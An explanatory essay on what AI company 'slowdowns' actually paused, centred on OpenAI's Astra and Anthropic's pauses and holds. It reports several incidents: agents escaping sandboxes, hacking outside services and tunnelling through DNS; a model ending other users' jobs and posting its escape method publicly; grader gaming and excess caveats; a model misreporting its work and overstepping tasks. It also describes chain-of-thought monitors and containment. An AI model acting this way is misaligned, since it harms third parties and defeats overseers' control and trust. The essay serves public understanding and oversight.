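# Telling a finished AI model held back for safety review from one still in development

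## How a frontier model is built and when it counts as finished

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly work as agents that write software or do research with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. A company usually has a working model for some weeks before the public can use it. During that time, the company tests the model and works on protections against misuse, and sometimes gives a government early access.

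In 2026 companies began to announce that they were slowing work on upcoming models for safety reasons. OpenAI did so in August with a model called Astra, which it released on 3 September. Such an announcement can mean that the company has a complete model and is keeping it from customers, or that it has stopped work that would have made the model more capable. The two situations look much alike from outside. Asking whether the model was "finished" doesn't distinguish them, because the way companies build these models allows a model to be finished in one respect and unfinished in another.

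### From text to product

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights, and the company saves a copy of them at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint (or a "snapshot" at some companies), is a model that somebody could run.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), an unusually full account of one model's development, reports a main run of 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A "mid-training" stage then used another 3.55 trillion, with more weight on science, mathematics and code. The result was a base model with its own name, MAI-Base-1. A base model has broad knowledge, but as Microsoft AI points out, pretraining doesn't settle how it should behave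 or work through a long task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies much of that. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Microsoft AI did this for thousands of steps and produced three specialist models, one for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then consolidated them into MAI-Thinking-1, which had not existed as a single file until that point.

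Microsoft AI also reports that performance rose "log-linearly" during RL, which means that each doubling of training produced roughly the same gain. A curve of that shape has no natural end, so somebody has to decide when to stop. The reason may be cost, a launch date or a rival's launch, none of which has much to do with whether the model is complete.

Safety training changes the weights too. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two steps of safety training. The model first learned from worked examples of reasoning about the company's refusal policy. It then went through RL on a mix of harmless and harmful requests, so that it would better distinguish between them. xAI also lowered the reward whenever a second model flagged a harmful tendency in Grok. A company still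 doing this kind of training is still changing the model, even if nobody expects it to get better at coding or mathematics.

Other safeguards run outside the model, so a company can spend weeks on them without changing the weights. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what an agent does. xAI put an input filter in front of Grok that stops almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. A company can also use different safeguards to make two products from one model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to the system card that Anthropic published for them in 2026. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

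Developers evaluate the model throughout this process. In its system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes testing several checkpoints during training. It also tested a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards to see what the model could do when it didn't refuse. The company based its final judgement of risk on the trend across checkpoints and on the release candidates, which are checkpoints it intends to release unless testing finds a problem.

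A company can start using its own unreleased model internally well before it has a release candidate. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. Anthropic had previously let staff use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it first kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team checked whether the model might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a comparable step for Astra, an evaluation that could block internal use.

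A company can also start using a model internally while it is still being trained. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. Four days later it put the model to work on some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and on 5 September the model's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the group that found the solution had around 10,000 agents working at once. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. The model was still in training when OpenAI published the result on 8 September.

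After using a model internally, a company may give selected outsiders limited access, usually before a general release. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. It had found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and it gave access only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

### Why the stages overlap

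In practice, these stages often overlap and repeat, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The main reason is that many checkpoints exist at once. While the newest is still in training, staff may be writing code with one from last week, and an outside evaluator may be testing one from last month. xAI gave outside evaluators an early checkpoint of Grok 4.20 but reported most of its own results for the one it finally deployed.

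A second reason is that evaluation sends a model back to training. In one test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, and it also ended every other user's similar jobs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions, and says it adjusted the training at several points in response. The 24-hour check had missed the worst of this behaviour, which came to light only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Internal use therefore served partly as testing, and I doubt that any one day in March marked the change from development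 to review.

Release doesn't end the process either, because a product's weights can change while its name stays the same. *Scope of testing*, a section of the December 2024 system card for OpenAI's o1 model, lists two checkpoints, one "near-final" and one for release. Between them, OpenAI did some further training on the same base model to make it better at following instructions and formats. According to the card, the model in actual use may score slightly differently again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI originally launched.

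### Five senses of "finished"

When somebody says that a model is finished, they may mean any of the following.

1. Pretraining is over. The company has a base model and will not repeat the largest stage.
2. Capabilities are near their final level. Further training will change the model's manners, or its reliability, more than what it can do.
3. The weights are frozen. The company has settled on a checkpoint and does not plan to train it further before release.
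4. The safeguards are ready, including the filters and monitors that run around the model.
5. The company has approved release.

The end of pretraining is the least informative milestone for an outsider, because much of what makes a current model useful or dangerous develops during RL. Near-final capability is more informative, but it is a judgement rather than a fact about a file, and the company can make it confidently only after release, by comparing the model with the released version. OpenAI thought its earlier safety results for o1 still applied after the last round of training, so the model had near-final capabilities before its weights were frozen.

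Frozen weights are closest to what most people picture when they hear that a model is complete. But freezing is partly a matter of intention, because even though a saved checkpoint never changes, the company can still decide to ship a later one instead.

Safeguards can be ready for some users and not for others. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public, vetted life scientists could get Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions in their field, while the equivalent for cybersecurity was still to come. The weights were the same in every case. A company can also decide not to approve a model for public release after training and testing it. Anthropic had a final snapshot of Mythos Preview and had tested it at length, but withheld it from the public even though the company's own safety policy did not require this.

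### An invented model

Suppose that a company called Northmoor is building a model called Kestrel. Both are invented, and so are the dates.

Pretraining ends on 20 January. By late March, after two months of RL, Kestrel's coding and mathematics scores are within a point or two of their final values, and Northmoor's engineers are using it every day. On 6 April Northmoor announces that it is "slowing Kestrel to strengthen its safety", and it stops RL on the model for two weeks. It resumes RL on 20 April, this time with safety training, because testers have seen Kestrel delete files that got in its way. On 2 May Northmoor freezes a checkpoint as its release candidate. Engineers then spend three weeks on a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks, which passes its tests on 23 May. The directors approve release on 27 May, and Northmoor releases Kestrel to the public the next day.

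| Sense of "finished" | 1 February | 6 April | 10 May | 25 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining is over | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Capabilities are near final | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The weights are frozen | no | no | yes | yes |
| The safeguards are ready | no | no | no | yes |
| The company has approved release | no | no | no | no |

When Northmoor made its announcement, Kestrel had its capabilities, but its weights were not yet final. A critic could therefore say that the company already had the model, and a spokesperson could say that it was still in development, without disagreeing about any facts.

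The table is also tidier than real development. Suppose that on 12 May a tester finds a trick that gets past the filter every time, and only another week of safety training can fix it. Northmoor resumes training and freezes a new checkpoint on 21 May. The "yes" for frozen weights on 10 May was reasonable at the time, but it describes a checkpoint that no customer will ever use.

### Holding a release and pausing development

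"Slowing" can refer to either a release hold or a development pause. A release hold delays outsiders' access to a model whose training is complete or nearly so. A development pause halts training, testing or other work that would change a model or produce a new one. Northmoor paused development of Kestrel, or at least the RL part of it, from 6 to 20 April, and held the release from 2 to 28 May.

During a release hold, the company forgoes sales, but its staff can keep using the model, including to build the next one. A development pause delays the capability for the company as much as for everyone else.

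Whether a release hold protects people less than a pause in development depends on the danger. A hold protects the public from criminal misuse about as well as a pause would, provided that nobody steals the weights. It does very little about what the model might do inside the company, because the company keeps running it. The Mythos Preview incidents, for example, happened before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) starts from the concern that building and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable, and it describes measures aimed at training itself.

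The line between a finished model held back for review and one still in development is not perfectly sharp. A release hold can include a few days of safety training, because the definition allows for training that is only nearly complete. A company can also pause some of the work on a model while the rest continues, so the model is both "paused" and "in progress" at the same time. Doubtful cases depend on what work stopped and whether that work would have changed the weights.

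### One model or a family

So far Kestrel has been a single model. But AI companies often use one name for a series of related models, some of which they may not have trained yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions training runs for "future versions of Astra", and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all its later releases.

The ambiguity matters when a company announces a slowdown. Suppose that on 13 April, with Kestrel's RL stopped, Northmoor uses the idle chips for a larger run that will become Kestrel 2. The 6 April statement is still true of Kestrel, but it would badly mislead readers who took "Kestrel" to mean the whole line or thought Northmoor as a company was training less. The opposite error is also possible. A company might pause the successor but release the current model on schedule, and critics would then think the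 pause had delayed nothing.

An outsider who reads such an announcement may therefore want to know what state the model was in on that date, what the company did to it afterwards, or what else the company trained in the meantime. On that date, Kestrel was close to its final ability but not frozen. It then sat idle for two weeks, went through twelve days of safety training, and waited almost four weeks for a filter and a signature. Northmoor was training Kestrel 2 for most of that time. Northmoor could answer any one of the three questions truthfully and still leave readers wrong about the other two.

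## What OpenAI slowed when it said it was slowing Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be skilled enough at cyberattacks to need much stronger protections. It released the model 27 days later, on 3 September. During those weeks and for some time before, the company stopped and restarted several kinds of work, only some of which concerned the model it released. The evidence suggests that Astra was nearly complete in early August, but its safeguards and successors were not.

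### The pause before the announcement

The slowdown began with an incident that did not involve Astra. In July, an OpenAI agent running on two advanced models escaped from the test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to meet the test's goal, according to a wire report in Shepparton News. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company had not named. OpenAI (2026) published an account of the incident on 21 July.

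Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored its staff's use of new models and its frontier RL runs. It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case. Some jobs resumed under tighter controls, and others had to wait for further changes.

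The company also paused RL for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the pause had included some of Astra's training. Neither post gives a start date, and OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked for one, according to Shepparton News. But the pause must have begun by about 4 August, because OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense on 18 August.

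So the RL pause began before the announcement of 7 August, and before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra, which it dates to the night of 6 August. The company links the pause to the Hugging Face incident. At the Black Hat security conference that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

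### The Critical threshold

The announcement itself was a short post, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of evaluations, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability in several fields and ties protections to each level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

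1. Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity. Such attacks are called zero-day exploits, because the software's makers have had no time to fix the flaw.
2. Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI had placed its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. A High model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. At Critical, the framework requires safeguards for internal use as well as release, because a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own could do serious harm during training or testing, with no customer involved.

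"Cannot rule out" is a precautionary standard, so OpenAI acted as if Astra had crossed the threshold, based on preliminary scores and expert judgement. It confirmed the rating on 1 September after more testing. For the hardest tests, its security experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, according to the system card published at release. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the public version. It built a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

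Those results are good evidence of what Astra could do by 1 September but weaker evidence of what it could do on 7 August, because OpenAI did not publish the early-August scores alongside them or identify the checkpoint that the experts tested. The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" could reflect a better model or better knowledge of the same one. At least one of the later tests was new. OpenAI built it from 20 browser flaws disclosed between June and August, because Astra had scored 100% on an older test and seemed to remember some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but recalled a different one and used that to get in.

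### What stopped and what restarted

According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to pausing development of a model at this threshold. OpenAI announced a narrower pause on 7 August. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and let the others continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection for the weights.

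OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Automated monitors scan the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If they detect what looks like a serious breach, they page staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 18 August a significant number of existing Astra jobs had still not been moved into this system, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

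The company's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September together give this picture of the stoppages:

| Work | Stopped | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet from research computers | straight after the Hugging Face incident | case by case |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra | after the incident, by about 4 August | after two weeks |
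| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | case by case, with much still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned RL run | no date given | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | no date given | still on hold on 1 September |

The large RL run matters most for judging how much the slowdown set OpenAI back. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had held back certain larger runs for "future versions of Astra" while it raised the safety and security standards for their training environment. The largest run resumed on 28 August, but it is unclear how far it had got before the hold, because OpenAI described it as "planned" in one post and "restarted" in the next.

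OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was continuing smaller-scale training and evaluations, along with other research and work on products for customers. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented the slowdown as a first step towards "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". He was describing an ambition for the whole industry, which does not imply that OpenAI had paused all its own work.

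The release also came in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had already announced that a small group of testers would get access to the most advanced cybersecurity uses before anyone else.

### Development, release or both

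OpenAI's post of 7 August describes measures to make "further development of this model" safe and secure. It does not use the word "slow" or mention a delay to the release. The talk of slowing came from Axios, which got the news from OpenAI first. Axios's headline was about the release, but its article reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that this could delay any release. The article also quoted a White House official who had learned from OpenAI of "their plans to delay the release". A reader of the article could therefore conclude either that OpenAI was still developing Astra or that it had finished the model and was holding it back.

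Later descriptions did not make clear what OpenAI had slowed. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which concerns the company's training in general. Shepparton News reported a pause in training on OpenAI's "next generation of models, called Astra", applying the name to a whole generation. On release day Axios said only that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing.

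OpenAI itself said on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release". This is the most accurate of the descriptions because it covers both kinds of delay, but it is vague about the amounts. The development delay included two weeks without certain RL training, plus whatever time the paused jobs lost while engineers moved them. No figure has been published for the release delay, and it can't be measured without an original release date. Axios noted on 7 August that the timing of the release was unclear. The 27 days are the time from the announcement to the release. Customers lost about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, and nothing if it had always planned to launch in early September.

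### How finished Astra was on 7 August

There is a fair amount of evidence that Astra was complete on 7 August and OpenAI was simply keeping it from customers. The model was already strong enough to raise the possibility of a Critical rating. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI. It seems unlikely that the company could have done much of a run that size in 27 days, with many Astra jobs on hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for software developers, lists 30 April 2026 as the date the model's knowledge ends. That date is consistent with pretraining having finished by the summer, but it is weak evidence because a company can settle its data long before it finishes training.

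OpenAI appears to have kept changing Astra after 7 August. Its 1 September post lists safeguards added since the Hugging Face incident, including training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. In its release statement, OpenAI adds that it trained the model to apply stricter limits to users it considers high-risk. This kind of training changes the model's weights. If Astra was finished on 7 August, OpenAI must have fit all the safety training it did after the incident into the few weeks before that date, and it had paused RL on models like Astra for at least part of that time. The phrase "further development of this model" also suggests work that changes the model itself.

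It is harder to judge how much the later training changed Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of disallowed cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse, and OpenAI ran the test without the released product's filters. OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol was likely to score low. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra scored well only because it had been trained on the same tricks.

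Astra refused far more often than Sol, but they are two different models. Measuring the effect of the August work would require comparing Astra in early August with Astra at release. OpenAI has given only one figure for Astra, so some unknown part of the improvement may predate the announcement.

OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, and planted a second copy of the answer in the systems around each task. A well-behaved model should leave that copy alone even when it can't solve the task. Sol tried to access the copy in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which began with pretraining, so a few weeks of work in August cannot account for all of the improvement. It also acknowledges that a test with two planted targets is limited evidence about other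 situations.

OpenAI may still have been changing Astra's weights, which would make it a model in training. OpenAI's post of 18 August gives this some support, since it says "some Astra training" already met the new security requirements. But the post also refers to "Astra models" in the plural, and OpenAI was preparing future versions, so the training could have been for a successor. In that case, the weights of the Astra that customers know might already have been frozen.

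OpenAI finished training the released Astra model before 1 September, probably in August. The system card includes a test of how a model behaves after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of its actions. OpenAI states that it built this test after Astra had completed training, and it had published the result by 1 September, so training must have ended early enough for staff to design the test, run it and write it up. Outsiders can't date the end of training more precisely, because the card gives no date for the final weights and the developers' page lists the default snapshot as "gpt-6-astra", with no date in the name.

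The large RL run doesn't support the view that the model was still in training either. OpenAI restarted it only six days before the 3 September release, and had described the larger runs it was holding back as work on future versions. This run was the biggest piece of training OpenAI is known to have stopped, and it was almost certainly never going to be part of the released model.

The remaining explanation, that Astra was nearly complete but its safeguards and successors were unfinished, accounts for more of the evidence than either alternative. On 7 August Astra had finished pretraining and was probably close to its final capabilities. Its weights were probably not frozen, its safeguards were not ready, and OpenAI had not approved its release. It was in much the same state as the invented Kestrel on the day of Northmoor's announcement. The safeguards were still rough at launch. OpenAI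 warned that they would interfere with legitimate work more than it intended, and it withheld the most sensitive uses for longer.

This conclusion depends most on the claim that Astra's capabilities were near final, and the evidence for that claim is indirect. If OpenAI published scores from early August and they were well below the released model's, that would mean Astra was less finished than it looks and the RL pause held back more than safety training.

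OpenAI combined a development pause with a release hold. It paused some of Astra's training, then held the release while it tested the model and built protections around it. For part of that time it also paused a successor, and that pause ended before the public had access to Astra. "Slowing Astra" was a fair summary, though it left out the successor.

### Whether OpenAI was waiting for the government

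The Trump administration had just developed a voluntary process that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The 27 days fit within that limit, but that doesn't show that OpenAI held Astra back so the US government could examine it.

OpenAI's post of 7 August gives a different reason for the new measures, its own Preparedness Framework. The post lists testing with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" as one of several steps, and describes it in the future tense. The White House official's remark supports this account, describing OpenAI as "voluntarily" informing the administration of plans it had already made. Officials had briefed selected companies on the government's review process only that week, and Axios reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who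 would carry it out.

OpenAI was open about it when the government held up one of its models. On 26 June it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and for a time gave access only to vetted partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as supporting extensive safety testing but disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers". In its August posts, OpenAI did not say that the government had asked it to delay Astra. That doesn't prove there was no request, but OpenAI had little reason to hide one after complaining publicly about the June delay.

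The administration reviewed Astra, as Altman confirmed at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 2 September, the day before the release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he calls the review a "productive process". He also told Axios that it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* gives a fuller account but does not date the review or name the agency responsible.

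OpenAI may have told officials about Astra before it reached its Critical finding. Shortly before 1 August, Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reported that Altman would meet the Treasury and Commerce secretaries as part of an effort to brief policymakers on OpenAI's "latest advanced model". Semafor did not name the model, and briefing officials on a model does not mean they tested it.

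The system card names no US agency. It includes results from several private testers and from the UK's AI Security Institute, the only government tester OpenAI identifies by name. The US review had evidently taken place by 2 September and may well have overlapped with the delay, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had to wait for it. The safety training and new monitoring would have taken up much of August anyway, and without dates for the review, outsiders can't tell whether the officials finished weeks before the release or the day before it.

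## What other pauses stopped and what they cost

OpenAI's August slowdown was hard to read because several kinds of work stopped at once. Most other cases are easier to sort. OpenAI or its rival Anthropic has at various times held a complete model back from customers, halted training partway through, postponed the start of a new model, and kept a new model out of some of its own research. The costs to the company differ a good deal:

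| What stops | What the company gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a complete model | sales of that model | its own use of the model, including to build the next one |
| Training already under way | research time, and sometimes the run itself | sales, existing models and saved checkpoints |
| Pretraining of a model not yet begun | time on the next model's schedule | sales, existing models, and chips it can use for other work |
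| Use of a new model in capabilities research | some of the speed of that research | sales, safety research and the use of older models |

These costs matter to outsiders because companies often cite them as proof of a slowdown, but they may not prove it.

### Complete models kept from customers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published its test results, but released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. OpenAI held back only the release, and in November anybody could run the full model and check that it performed as OpenAI had described nine months earlier.

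GPT-4 spent almost as long out of public view, but without an announcement. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, it said the model had finished training the previous August. This evidently meant pretraining, since OpenAI also said it had spent six months making the model safer and better behaved. Before the release, OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for programming and customer support, and Microsoft ran it in its Bing search engine for the last five weeks. If OpenAI had announced in the autumn of 2022 that it was "slowing GPT-4" for safety, that would have been about as true as some statements companies made in 2026.

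Holds can also be very short. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round and rivals were preparing their own launches, but he delayed the release for more tests. After almost a week, the testers decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg account.

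That July OpenAI held back a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman said it needed more safety tests and pointed out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. OpenAI had already delayed the same model in June, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. That time Altman spoke of an unexpected and impressive result, not of danger.

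Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is closer to the GPT-2 case. Anthropic said publicly that the model was complete, and the partners with access could check whether it was as strong as the company claimed.

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to Astra that it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the new model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It had also become more persistent, which is useful in an agent but harmful when the agent is doing something it shouldn't. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

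News outlets disagreed about what had happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* called it a delay, while Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* said OpenAI had scrapped the public release, but also reported that it would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model, perhaps for later versions of GPT-6. If so, customers will probably never use the checkpoint that failed, and the model is back in development rather than on hold before release.

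A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, and the first weeks of sales may be worth the most because rivals soon catch up. The loss is limited because many subscribers keep paying for the current model and the company doesn't need chips to serve the new one to the public. Its staff can also keep using the new model, so after a hold of several months the company may be further ahead of what the public can see than it was when the hold began.

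### Training halted partway

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its training environment, which was meant to have no access to the live internet. It had been asked to identify someone from clues in a blog post. When its searches failed, it found that the environment could still reach the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and it used DNS requests to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more.

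The run should have stopped automatically, but staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, which says the company abandoned that model for good. It also "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model rather than training it.

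OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI decided to pause its other models later, a few hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report. If that is right, the 11 days run from the first stop to the general restart, and most of OpenAI's frontier training was paused for only about six of them.

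It is also unclear whether pretraining stopped at all, although the headlines suggested that everything had. Pretraining doesn't normally involve tools, and OpenAI described what it restarted on 1 October as "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference".

OpenAI used some of the computing power to test its own defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models and a large amount of computing power to attack its own containment. Teams of agents escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train and take tests, and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

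Even so, OpenAI gave up more than it would have in a release hold. It lost one training run, though outsiders don't know how large that run was. For at least several days it also lost most internal use of its best models with tools, which a release hold would not have affected. If GPT-6.1 was among those models, its staff could hardly have used it as an agent during those days, when OpenAI was also refusing to sell it.

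Anthropic's pause that summer was narrower. In July and August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic responded by pausing its "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the software in which the model attempts them. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments were still on hold pending a manual review, and others pending a better monitor.

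The post also described some earlier interruptions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview and went back to an older checkpoint because the model had learned to game its graders. It had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, because staff were producing new ones faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. A freeze like this needn't stop training, since a company can keep using its existing environments, but it does take up people's time. That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, took some researchers off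 pretraining and RL, and paused most new product features.

### Pretraining put off

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Because pretraining had not begun, the delay clearly did not hold back a finished model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

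Anthropic loses time on the next model, since every later stage also starts later unless the company shortens one of them. It can still use the chips to serve customers, run experiments or do more RL on models it already has. Researchers can also make up some of the lost time by spending the six weeks improving the plan for the run.

The movement of staff may be a better measure of the cost, because people moved to safety and security can't spend the same hours making the next model more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to that work, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leads.

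How much progress a six-week delay holds up depends on how fast the company is improving its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies, had recently studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay in late 2026 held up about as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

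The essay may also have included a release hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it became better at flagging misuse. Most headlines were about the training delay, but a halt to releases would affect customers sooner.

### A wait before internal use

Anthropic also adopted what it called an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Safety research is exempt. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He wants the law to require a longer wait.

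This is almost the reverse of a release hold. In principle, Anthropic could sell a new model to the public on the first day and still have to keep it out of its own capabilities research for another thirteen days. The restriction does hamper that research, because Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. But researchers still have the previous model, so they only go without the new model's improvements for two weeks.

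The 14-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview. How much delay it causes will depend on when the 14 days begin. Companies often use checkpoints while training continues, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Unless Anthropic applies the rule to such checkpoints too, a model could contribute to capabilities research for weeks, then have to stop for 14 days once it finishes training. Someone at Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier.

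### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, is not bound by it, and cannot prove it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. It carries less as their interests diverge, and none if the speaker would want the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth was. AI companies are often close to that last position, because they would like the public to think them careful whether or not they have slowed down.

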